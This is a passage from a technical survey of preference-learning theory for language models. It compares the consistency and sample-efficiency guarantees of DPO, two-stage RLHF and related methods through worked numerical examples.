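Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which surrogates lead to the same decisions as the count. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every pair on which opinion is not evenly split, forcing the model into a tie or the minority's order raises the lowest average loss it can reach. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The logistic loss is calibrated, with slope −1/2 at zero. A loss equal to $e^{-2u}$ for negative *u* and $e^{-u}$ for positive *u* is convex and decreasing, but it is not calibrated because it has a kink at zero. Whenever the majority is smaller than two thirds, the average loss is lowest at zero, so the fitted model predicts a tie.

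Calibration also gives a numerical guarantee, which Wills and colleagues apply to DPO. Suppose a share $\eta$ of people prefer A and the model predicts *q*. The excess loss on the pair, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is the KL divergence between the two probabilities. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's) it is at least $2(\eta-q)^2$. If the model orders the pair wrongly, $\eta$ and *q* lie on opposite sides of one half, so the accuracy it gives up, $|2\eta-1|$, is at most $2|\eta-q|$. Combining the two and averaging over pairs gives

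$$\text{accuracy shortfall} \le \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

If the excess loss is 0.01, the shortfall is therefore at most 14 percentage points, and if it is 0.0001, at most 1.4. Bartlett and colleagues show that the guarantee improves when few pairs are close to evenly split. If the majority is at least 70% on every pair, their argument limits the shortfall to 4.9 times the excess loss, or 4.9 points for an excess of 0.01.

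These guarantees measure the excess against the best predictor of any form, whereas reward models and DPO policies are limited to one score per response.

### A three-response example

Suppose three responses to one prompt meet in the following proportions.

| Pair | Comparisons | Share preferring the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 100 | 60% | 0.405 |
| B, C | 500 | 90% | 2.197 |
| A, C | 1,000 | 75% | 1.099 |

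The order A, B, C contradicts 340 of the 1,600 judgments, fewer than any other order. But the scores that minimise the logistic loss put B first and predict that A beats B only 37% of the time. As in the earlier example with rare A–B comparisons, the other two pairs mostly determine the scores.

The example illustrates a theorem from *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013), which extends their earlier paper *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*. No loss that sums a convex function of the score differences, weighted by the observed preferences, is consistent for the order that contradicts the fewest judgments. This is true even when the data have little noise. By their definition, noise is low when the net majority for A over C (here 500) is at least as large as the majorities for A over B and B over C combined (here 20 + 400).

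Duchi and colleagues show that finding the order of many responses with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no loss that a computer can minimise in polynomial time is consistent for this problem in general. They propose combining many judgments about the same query into one set of scores before fitting. This helps little with language-model data, where a response often appears in just one comparison.

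Maximum likelihood is still consistent when the Bradley-Terry model holds. These preferences violate that model, which would require A to beat C 93% of the time instead of 75%.

### Triangle-curl

Score differences have to cancel around any three responses:

$$(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0.$$

The log-odds of real preferences need not. In the example they add up to 0.405 + 2.197 − 1.099 = 1.504. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl, and turn it into a measure for a whole population of preferences. With *f* for the log-odds, the triangle-curl is

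$$\mathcal{I}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(Y_1,Y_2)+f(Y_2,Y_3)+f(Y_3,Y_1)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are independent draws from the distribution that supplies the responses. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Cyclic preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, always have positive curl, but so can preferences with a perfectly consistent order, as in the table.

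The curl limits how well any set of scores can do. The logistic loss curves by at most 1/4, so being wrong about a log-odds by an amount *g* costs at most $g^2/8$ in excess loss. The scores with the smallest mean squared error give each response its average log-odds against a random alternative, and the error that remains is $\mathcal{I}(f)/3$. Multiplying the two gives an excess loss of at most $\mathcal{I}(f)/24$. A real network may not be able to express those best scores $s^*$ either, and its best achievable excess loss is at most

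$$\frac18\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f),$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the score difference under the network's closest approximation *s*.

A larger network reduces only the first term, because the curl is a property of the preferences. Even that reduction can be slow. The rate that Wills and colleagues derive for standard (ReLU) networks depends on the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions and the smoothest functions they cover, doubling both depth and width lowers the error bound by only about 5%. They also prove that if the true and predicted probabilities all stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}(f)/6$, whatever the size of the network.

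The proportions in the table would arise if a sampler drew each response independently, choosing A with probability 2/13, B with 1/13 and C with 10/13. The triangle-curl is then 0.124 and the upper bound 0.0051, not far above the true minimum of 0.0041. The lower bound, about 0.0002, is much looser. Converting loss to accuracy adds more slack. The square-root rule allows a shortfall of 9 points, but the actual shortfall is 0.5, since only the rare A–B pair is ordered wrongly.

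With finite data, the bound gains two more terms, one for the flexibility of the network and one for chance. If scores lie between −2 and 2, then with 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence the chance term is 0.035, which by itself allows a shortfall of 26 points. Reducing that to one point would take nearly 50 billion comparisons. The bound is useful for identifying separate sources of error, but it is too conservative for deciding how many labels to collect.

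The curl results also exclude pairs on which everyone agrees, because their log-odds are infinite. Nobody can yet estimate the triangle-curl from a dataset, and Wills and colleagues leave that to future work. A direct estimate would need all three comparisons among the same three responses, which most language-model datasets lack.

### The vacuous-bound theorem

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure excess loss and excess error against the best model in a given class, instead of the best conceivable predictor. They then look for a function $\Gamma$, continuous at zero and never decreasing, such that

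$$\text{excess ranking error}\le\Gamma(\text{excess loss})$$

for every model in the class and every distribution of pairs. They prove that any such $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere. An error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is vacuous.

The main assumption is that the class is equicontinuous in an unusual sense: for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every model in the class. Responses that are near-synonyms are the obvious candidates. The class must also contain a model that scores every response zero and, for any single pair of responses, a model that orders them correctly.

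The proof needs only a distribution consisting of one pair of near-synonyms, whose scores differ by at most 0.01 under every model in the class, with everyone preferring the second. Some model orders the pair correctly, so the lowest error is zero. A model that scores everything zero produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong's convention resolves in favour of the first response, so its error is 1. Its logistic loss is log 2, or 0.6931, and no model in the class can get below 0.6881. Its excess loss is therefore only about 0.005, while its excess error is 1, the largest possible. Choosing ever closer synonyms drives the excess loss to zero and leaves the error at 1, so $\Gamma(0)$ must be at least 1. The convention about ties does not matter much, because even a model that scores the wrong response higher has an excess loss of at most 0.01 here.

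The abstract of *Mind the Gap* states that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem does not show this, because the loss in its proof stays near 0.69. If the average logistic loss approaches zero, so does the error, because every misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) gives the general form of this argument, which is that the average of a surrogate that lies above the 0–1 loss everywhere is an upper bound on the average 0–1 loss. An average logistic loss of 0.05 means that at most 7.2% of pairs are in the wrong order, for any model and any distribution. When people disagree, the loss cannot get that low. If opinion splits 70–30 on every pair, the minimum loss is 0.611 and the bound is 88%, which is too loose to be useful.

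### What a margin buys and costs

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is a margin. Suppose every model in the class separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, and for each pair some model separates it by exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. For DPO, they measure $\gamma$ on the log-probability ratio before multiplication by $\beta$. The guarantee becomes

$$\text{excess ranking error}\le\frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\times\text{excess loss},$$

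with correction terms when no single model is best on every pair at once. To see why, write $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ and take a pair on which a majority $\eta$ agrees. Ordering it wrongly costs $2\eta-1$ in accuracy. It also costs at least $(2\eta-1)\big[\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big]$ in loss, and the bracket equals $\beta\gamma$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=10$, an excess loss of 0.02 limits the excess error to 2 points. With $\gamma=1$ the limit is 20 points.

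A neural network can hardly meet this condition. If its scores vary continuously with the prompt, and it prefers A for one prompt and B for another, then the difference between their scores is zero for some prompt in between. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the condition suits only models whose preferences are the same for every prompt or whose scores can jump, such as decision trees. They therefore put the margin into the loss, replacing $\Phi(u)$ with $\Phi(u-\gamma)$, so that a pair in the right order still incurs a substantial loss if its scores are too close.

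A misordered pair now has a loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, so the factor in the guarantee is $1/\Phi(-\gamma)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. But the bound now also includes an approximation gap, which measures how far the class falls short of the margin. If scores can differ by at most *K*, and *K* is smaller than $\gamma$, the gap is at least $\Phi(K-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$, even for a class that can order every pair correctly. With $\beta=1$, *K* = 2 and $\gamma=4$, this ratio is 0.53, so the bound does not rule out that a model that minimises the shifted loss perfectly gets about half the pairs wrong. Without a margin, the ratio is 0.18. Losses that penalise large violations more steeply have a smaller gap at a given margin. For a cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)^3$, the ratio is 0.22 instead of 0.53.

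The shifted loss does not help with the near-synonyms either. For them, *K* is 0.01 or less and the gap is close to 1, so the new bound is as uninformative as the old one. A margin in the loss therefore does not restore a useful guarantee on the pair that proves Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem, although they describe a margin as necessary for consistency. They also propose a margin that shrinks for similar responses. Its guarantee is no stronger when two responses are almost indistinguishable to the model, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

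Ordinary DPO is consistent on finite, separable data. The distribution must contain finitely many pairs, with unanimous and non-contradictory labels. Some setting of the network must order them all correctly, and multiplying its logits (the raw outputs that determine the probabilities) by any positive constant must give another permissible network. As the constant grows, every margin then tends to infinity and the loss tends to zero. On 10,000 equally common pairs, an average loss below 0.000069 proves that every pair is in the right order, because a single mistake would raise the average above that. But reducing the loss towards zero also drives the probability of every rejected response towards zero, even if the reference policy was split almost evenly between the two responses. The guarantee also covers only the pairs in the finite set.

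### Why the two analyses do not conflict

Wills and colleagues show that a small excess loss guarantees good accuracy, while Mohri and Zhong prove that it need not. The results differ mostly because they measure excess loss against different baselines. Wills and colleagues use the best conceivable predictor, which has a loss of zero on the unanimous pair of near-synonyms, so the all-zero model has an excess of 0.693. At that value, the square-root bound correctly allows any error. Mohri and Zhong use the best model in the restricted class, which gives an excess of only 0.005. They therefore treat the model's poor accuracy as a failure of the loss, whereas Wills and colleagues would treat it as a limit of the network.

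Mohri and Zhong also require a single bound to hold for all distributions, including one that contains only the hardest pair. If 3% of the pairs in a real dataset are too similar for the network to separate, misordering all of them adds at most 3 percentage points to the error. Their theorem therefore does not show that DPO fails on any particular dataset.

Equicontinuity also probably does not describe the networks in use. If a model separates a pair and its outputs can be scaled freely, then some model in the class separates that pair by an arbitrarily large margin. A class that satisfies the conditions for the positive result on finite data therefore cannot be equicontinuous in Mohri and Zhong's sense. The negative theorem fits networks with bounded outputs better, but it applies to them only if there is an infinite supply of ever closer pairs, which is impossible when a limit on length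 makes the number of possible texts finite. A milder concern remains, because when a network can give two responses only slightly different scores, ordering them correctly does little to reduce the loss.

A developer can estimate how often a trained model misorders pairs by counting its mistakes on held-out comparisons, without needing a theorem about surrogate losses. With 2,000 comparisons, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

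### Win rate as the target

Ordering pairs correctly does not guarantee good output. Zhang and Ranganath, who judge output by win rate, distinguish two properties of a training objective. An objective has win rate-consistency if its optimum has the highest possible win rate, and win rate-correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves win rate. Maximising win rate directly has both properties. When the objective includes a KL penalty, as in RLHF, correspondence means that any improvement in the objective either raises the win rate or brings the policy closer to the reference policy. DPO targets the same optimal policy as RLHF, but its loss has neither form of correspondence.

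One reason is that the loss depends only on a fixed set of pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer either of them to C, and the dataset compares only A with B. With $\beta=1$, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 50% |
| First candidate | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0.611 | 53% |
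| Second candidate | 14% | 6% | 80% | 0.611 | 27% |

Both candidates minimise the DPO loss, because both raise A relative to B by the right factor. One of them gives the worst answer 80% of the time. Moving from the reference policy to that candidate lowers the loss, but it also lowers the win rate and increases the KL divergence. Collecting comparisons that include C would fix this example, but a dataset cannot cover every response that might gain probability.

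Drawing fresh pairs from the policy during training does not restore the correspondence between loss and win rate either, because the logistic loss is lowest when the policy accurately predicts what share of people prefer each response. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each with probability 50%, and 70% of people prefer A. A policy that answers A 70% of the time matches that preference exactly, with a loss of 0.611 and a win rate of 54%. Answering A 95% of the time raises the win rate to 59%, but also raises the loss to 0.935. Part of this is intentional, since RLHF with $\beta=1$ also produces a policy that answers A 70% of the time. But it makes the DPO loss a poor guide to which checkpoint produces the best answers. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing by win rate instead.

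Having the right objective did not guarantee better results in their experiments. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on two datasets, using a judge model both to label the preferences and to measure win rates. They tested 72 variants of direct win-rate optimisation, with different penalties, transformations of the preference probability and ways of estimating it. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. No choice was consistently best, and even giving the method the judge's own preference probabilities did not reliably help. The amount by which training reduced the loss predicted win rate better than any of these choices did. RLHF, which has the theoretical advantage over DPO here, fell well short of the win rate that its optimal policy should have reached.

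## Theory of training with one shared reward: direct and two-stage methods compared

If everyone shares one reward $r^*$ and every label follows the Bradley-Terry model, any difference between DPO and two-stage training must come from the models, the optimiser or the data. Both methods derive from the same KL-regularised objective, so it is natural to compare their policies by the value of that objective under the true reward, $J(\pi)$, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

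### When both methods give the same policy

Both methods minimise the logistic loss. Two-stage training searches over the reward model's functions, $\mathcal{F}$, and DPO searches over the rewards its policies induce, $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. If both sets contain $r^*$, and unlimited comparisons link all the responses, both methods find $r^*$ (up to a constant for each prompt). Two-stage training must then find the policy that maximises *J*, while DPO already has it, because its policy is optimal for the reward it induces.

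If the two sets are the same, both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they arrive at the same reward and the same policy, even if the true reward is not in the sets. Shi and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and credit the first version to Gokul Swamy and colleagues. The reasoning also holds for a finite sample if the loss has a unique minimum and the reinforcement learning finds the true maximum. A gap in sample efficiency therefore requires imperfect optimisation or a difference in model classes, regularisation or data.

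### When a model class is too limited

In practice, the reward model class and the policy class rarely match. For example, one well-known early system combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues work out which method gives the higher *J* when there is no sampling error and the optimiser is perfect.

| Reward class contains $r^*$ | Policy class contains the optimum | Higher *J* |
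|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and $\mathcal{F}=\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ | Equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one set contains the other | Either |

When only the policy class is too small, two-stage training still learns the true reward and then picks the best available policy. DPO picks the policy whose induced reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy. When only the reward class is too small, two-stage training loses information in the first stage. For example, if the reward model can only give A and B the same reward, two-stage training leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy, however many labels there are, while DPO can still learn the preference. In the last row, even the method with the larger class can end up with a lower *J*, because a closer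 fit to the comparisons does not guarantee a higher *J*.

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy during training and has them labelled. This changes which errors the loss penalises most, so it can help when both classes are equally limited, but it does not always help when only the policy class is limited. Shi and colleagues tried a sampler called PILAF, which uses two kinds of pairs. In some, both responses come from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With PILAF, the gradient of the DPO loss matches that of *J* except for a term that depends on the squared error in the reward differences. If the policy class cannot express the true reward, that error never disappears, and two-stage training still performs better in their numerical example.

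They also argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probabilities for each token must also account for how the response will continue. Suppose a two-word answer earns a reward of 1 if its second word is right, regardless of the first. The reference policy gets the second word right 90% of the time after one opening word and 10% after another. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the better opening by a factor of about 2.2. DPO has to learn to favour that opening, while the reward model only has to learn which second word is correct.

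### The geometry of DPO's error

Gopalan and colleagues describe the case of a limited policy class geometrically. The true rewards of all prompt-response pairs are the coordinates of one point in a high-dimensional space. The rewards the network can induce form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. If the point lies off the surface, DPO converges to the closest point on it, with distance depending on how often each pair occurs in the data.

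Their smallest example has three responses and one parameter. The rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it gives each response probability 1/3. Up to a constant, the induced rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. The surface of induced rewards is therefore a line, and any policy in this family that ranks A above C must rank B below C.

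If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches the gap of 1 between them by setting $\theta=1/\beta$. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. The table shows the results for $\beta=1$ and unlimited labels.

| Training | A | B | C | Average reward | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
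| DPO, nearly all pairs A–B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Two-stage training | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the A–C case, DPO produces a worse policy than the one it started from, even though every label follows the Bradley-Terry model and the optimiser is perfect. If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, the order of A and B reverses once A–C pairs exceed about 65% of the data.

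Two-stage training avoids this because the reward model can represent all three rewards, but it needs a few comparisons that include B. If the reward gap between A and C is known precisely, ten comparisons that include B, five against A and five against C, are enough for the reward model to rank B above A about 89% of the time.

The reversal depends on an unusual dataset. In the general set-up of Gopalan and colleagues, the pairs come from the reference policy. That policy is uniform here, so all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would put B first. A dataset as skewed as the example's would have to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons of another model's responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO's possible solutions and its convergence depend on where the responses come from.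 In the paper's simplified model, more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and lead to better policies.

The two methods are closer than the example suggests when $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays near the reference. Gopalan and colleagues show that the two-stage solution is then approximately

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big],$$

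where $\theta_0$ is the reference policy's parameter vector, *F* is its Fisher information matrix (the average outer product of the gradient $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}$ with itself) and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of *F*. This is a least-squares fit of the true reward by the induced rewards, with each response weighted by its reference probability. DPO makes nearly the same fit if the reward gaps are small and the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. In the example, two-stage training gives $\theta\approx-0.5/\beta$, and DPO with equally common pairs gives $-0.43/\beta$.

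### The auxiliary-variable remedy

By the same formula, any change $\delta$ to the rewards that satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}]=0$ leaves the two-stage solution unchanged. To correct DPO, Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO method adds such a $\delta$ to the induced reward inside the DPO loss and trains it together with the policy. The auxiliary variables $\delta$ absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts $\theta$.

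In the example, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition requires $\delta$ to be equal for A and B. Adding 1.5 to both, the loss can match the true rewards exactly:

$$\beta\theta+1.5=1,\qquad-\beta\theta+1.5=2.$$

Both equations give $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, which is the two-stage solution for large $\beta$. This value no longer depends on how common each pair is, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. At $\beta=10$ it is within about 5% of the exact two-stage value. At $\beta=1$ it is only half the exact value, and *J* is 1.12 instead of 1.15.

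The practical version of AuxDPO gives each training pair two auxiliary variables, one per response, and replaces the strict condition with a penalty. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for those responses may be linearly independent. In that case, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the sample version of the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit would then come from a penalty soft enough to let $\delta$ differ from zero, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns unlimited data. The evidence for using AuxDPO on language models is therefore mainly experimental.

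### The direction of the KL divergence

In 2024, Ji and colleagues gave a different explanation for why DPO falls short when the policy class is limited. They argued that maximising *J* minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{r^*})$, but DPO minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{r^*}\|\pi)$. If a network can express only one peak, minimising the reverse divergence fits it to one peak of the optimal policy, while minimising the forward divergence spreads it across several peaks and the poor responses between them.

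Ji and colleagues propose an alternative, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), which draws *K* responses to each prompt from the reference policy. It turns the trained policy's induced rewards for those responses into a probability distribution *p* and a reward model's scores into another distribution *q*, then minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$. A version of DPO generalised to *K* responses minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$. They prove that as *K* goes to infinity, the gradient of the EXO loss matches that of the reverse KL divergence between whole policies, and the gradient of the generalised DPO loss matches that of the forward KL divergence.

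Ordinary preference data have *K* = 2 and no reward model. For this case Ji and colleagues replace *q* with a softened label, which gives the preferred response probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other $\varepsilon$. The exactness theorem does not cover this version, and the loss turns out to be inconsistent for the optimal policy. If a share $\eta$ of labels favour A, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives an induced reward difference of

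$$h=(2\eta-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

when it should be $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With $\eta=0.6$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, *h* converges to 0.92 instead of 0.405. Choosing $\varepsilon=0.116$ corrects this pair, but a pair with $\eta=0.9$ then converges to 1.62 instead of 2.20. EXO still gets the order of a single pair right, and it may do well in practice, as it did in their experiments. However, with pairwise labels it is DPO that is consistent when the policy class is rich enough.

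The direction of the divergence may also matter less than the choice of pairs. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the policy that minimises the forward divergence answers B 57% of the time and has a *J* of 1.14, while the policy that minimises the reverse divergence answers B 66% of the time and has a *J* of 1.15. DPO trained mostly on A–C pairs has a *J* of 0.58, so the direction explains little of its failure there. The two directions could differ more for a policy with sharply separated peaks.

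*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) later questioned the intuition about peaks. It shows that the number of peaks covered by a policy trained this way depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. For example, if two answers have equal reward and the reference policy prefers one of them nine to one, the optimal policy keeps that ratio for every value of $\beta$, so even a perfect fit is lopsided. This does not refute Ji and colleagues, who take the target as given and ask how a limited network approximates it, but it does show that a lack of variety in the output is poor evidence about which divergence training minimised.

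The picture of a single-peaked policy may also mislead, because pretrained language models already have several peaks. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reverses the usual intuition. Fitting a new task with the forward divergence can pull probability away from existing abilities, while the reverse divergence can move one peak and leave the others alone. The book compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, so its argument applies to DPO only by analogy.

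### A sparse reward and limited labels

With unlimited data and rich enough classes, the methods tie. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which they nevertheless need different numbers of labels. A response consists of two tokens, *a* and *b*, and its reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b).$$

Here $\psi$ gives *d* numerical features, *w* is a vector of weights with only *k* nonzero entries, and $e_1$ picks out a single feature. Both methods receive the weights for the second token in advance, so they need to learn only those for the first.

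The reward model has to estimate *w*, which is sparse. DPO has to estimate the weights that determine the policy's choice of first token. Those weights also account for the benefit of later tokens, averaged over the reference policy's continuations. That benefit can depend on all *d* features, so the vector DPO has to estimate is dense even though *w* is sparse.

For the reward model, Shi and colleagues use an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the total absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. They measure the mean squared error in the reward differences on the *n* training pairs. Up to constants and logarithms of the permitted failure probability, the results are

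$$\text{reward model}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad\text{DPO}\gtrsim\frac dn.$$

A plausible value for *d* is 4,096, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list as the number of features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Let *k* be 10 and ignore the constants. To reach an error of 0.1, the reward model needs about 8,300 comparisons and DPO at least 41,000. For an error of 0.01, the reward model needs about 832,000 and DPO at least 410,000, so the theorem no longer shows which method needs fewer. It shows an advantage for the reward model only while *n* is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, about 200,000 here. For the gap in *J*, the upper bound for two-stage training shrinks only in proportion to $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, so the advantage is guaranteed only up to about 15,000 comparisons, leaving aside factors that depend on the data.

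The bound for the reward model is an upper limit and may be loose, and the bound for DPO is a lower limit, so DPO may not overtake the reward model beyond those points. The reward model's advantage comes from combining a sparse reward with a penalty that exploits sparsity, so an unpenalised reward model would not have the same guarantee. A modified direct method could also recover the advantage in this example. The second token's weights are known, so one could calculate the expected benefit of each first token and subtract it, which would leave a sparse vector to estimate. With real language models, that calculation would require averaging over an enormous number of continuations, which a separate reward model avoids.

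### Rates that favour direct methods

In other analyses, the statistical error of direct methods falls at least as fast as that of two-stage methods. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 analysis by Andi Nika and colleagues, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. The statistical error is on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ for two-stage training and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO, so DPO has the smaller error once the number of comparisons *n* exceeds about $d/\beta^2$. With *d* = 1,000, this threshold is 100,000 comparisons if $\beta=0.1$ and 1,000 if $\beta=1$. The analysis measures reward without the KL penalty, so both methods also have a bias that more labels do not remove.

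The slower rate is not inherent in fitting a reward model, however. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that maximum likelihood followed by the exactly optimal policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best *J* with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. One way to see why is that *J* is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error:

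$$J(\pi_{r^*})-J(\pi_{\hat r})\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{r^*}}(\hat r-r^*).$$

Reward errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks like $1/n$. If DPO searches exactly the policies that correspond to the candidate rewards, it is the same estimator as the two-stage method and has the same guarantee. But the constant can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The online bound for general preferences is proportional to that factor.

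*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also finds a $1/n$ rate for both approaches. It assumes that there is a target language model $\pi^*$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on their probabilities under $\pi^*$, raised to a power $\gamma$. For a direct loss similar to DPO's, the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the trained policy is at most on the order of

$$\frac{C_\Pi\log|\Pi|}{\gamma^2 n},$$

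where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $C_\Pi$ measures how poorly the sampled responses cover those that matter under the target. For a two-stage method that adds an entropy bonus to the usual objective, the bound is

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}\log|\mathcal R|}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. (Both leave out the permitted failure probability.) Suppose both coverage factors are 20, $\gamma=1$, $\log|\Pi|=1{,}000$ and $\log|\mathcal R|=100$. The direct bound is then 20,000/*n* and the two-stage bound 3,000/*n*. The two-stage method uses labelled pairs only to choose a reward function, and fits the policy to responses it generates itself. If the reward class is as large as the policy class, the advantage disappears. Since both are upper bounds, they show how a two-stage advantage could arise, but they do not prove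 that the direct method needs more labels.

### New comparisons during training

The strongest recent result for direct methods concerns data collection. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a form of DPO that repeatedly draws a batch of pairs from its current policy, obtains labels and updates the policy. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation, and that this class of policies contains the optimal one.

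Their coverage factor *C* is large when the reference policy rarely produces the kinds of variation that matter under the optimal policy. They prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to comparisons drawn from the reference policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$. This limit applies to both DPO and two-stage training on a fixed dataset. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. The first batch moves the policy closer to the optimum, so the next batch contains more informative pairs, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

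With *C* = 10,000 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formulas give 4 million labels for a fixed dataset and about 30,000 for on-policy DPO, ignoring constants. The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because each label is noisy and estimating even one reward gap takes about $4/\varepsilon^2$ labels, however well the pairs are chosen. On-policy sampling can greatly reduce the number of extra labels needed when coverage is poor, but it cannot remove that noise.

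Kim and colleagues also propose choosing an especially informative set of pairs before training and combining it with on-policy sampling. The combined method removes the dependence on *C* and takes only two rounds. Well-designed data can therefore replace many rounds of new labels, at least when the relevant features are known.

These results support collecting new comparisons more than they support the direct loss itself. Kim and colleagues note that their techniques extend to other methods that collect on-policy preferences in batches, which could include two-stage training with a regularly updated reward model. Still, they show that plain DPO can have the faster rate without a reward model or a special exploration bonus. A developer with a fixed dataset cannot use this advantage, and if the policy class is too small, new pairs may not close the gap, as in Shi and colleagues' example.

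## Theory of pooled data: what comparisons from differing people can reveal

The comparison of DPO with two-stage training assumed that everyone shares one reward. Shirali and colleagues drop that assumption and divide the population into user types. Type *u* makes up a share $p_u$ of the population, has its own reward function $r(y;u)$ and follows the Bradley-Terry model. If nobody records who gave which label, the data can show only the pooled probability

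$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_u p_u\,\sigma\big(r(A;u)-r(B;u)\big).$$

A type can be defined by something other than demographics. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, including the instructions annotators received.

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half is indifferent. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Under Bradley-Terry, A would beat C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, because the indifferent half splits evenly on every pair, which limits any pooled share to 75%.

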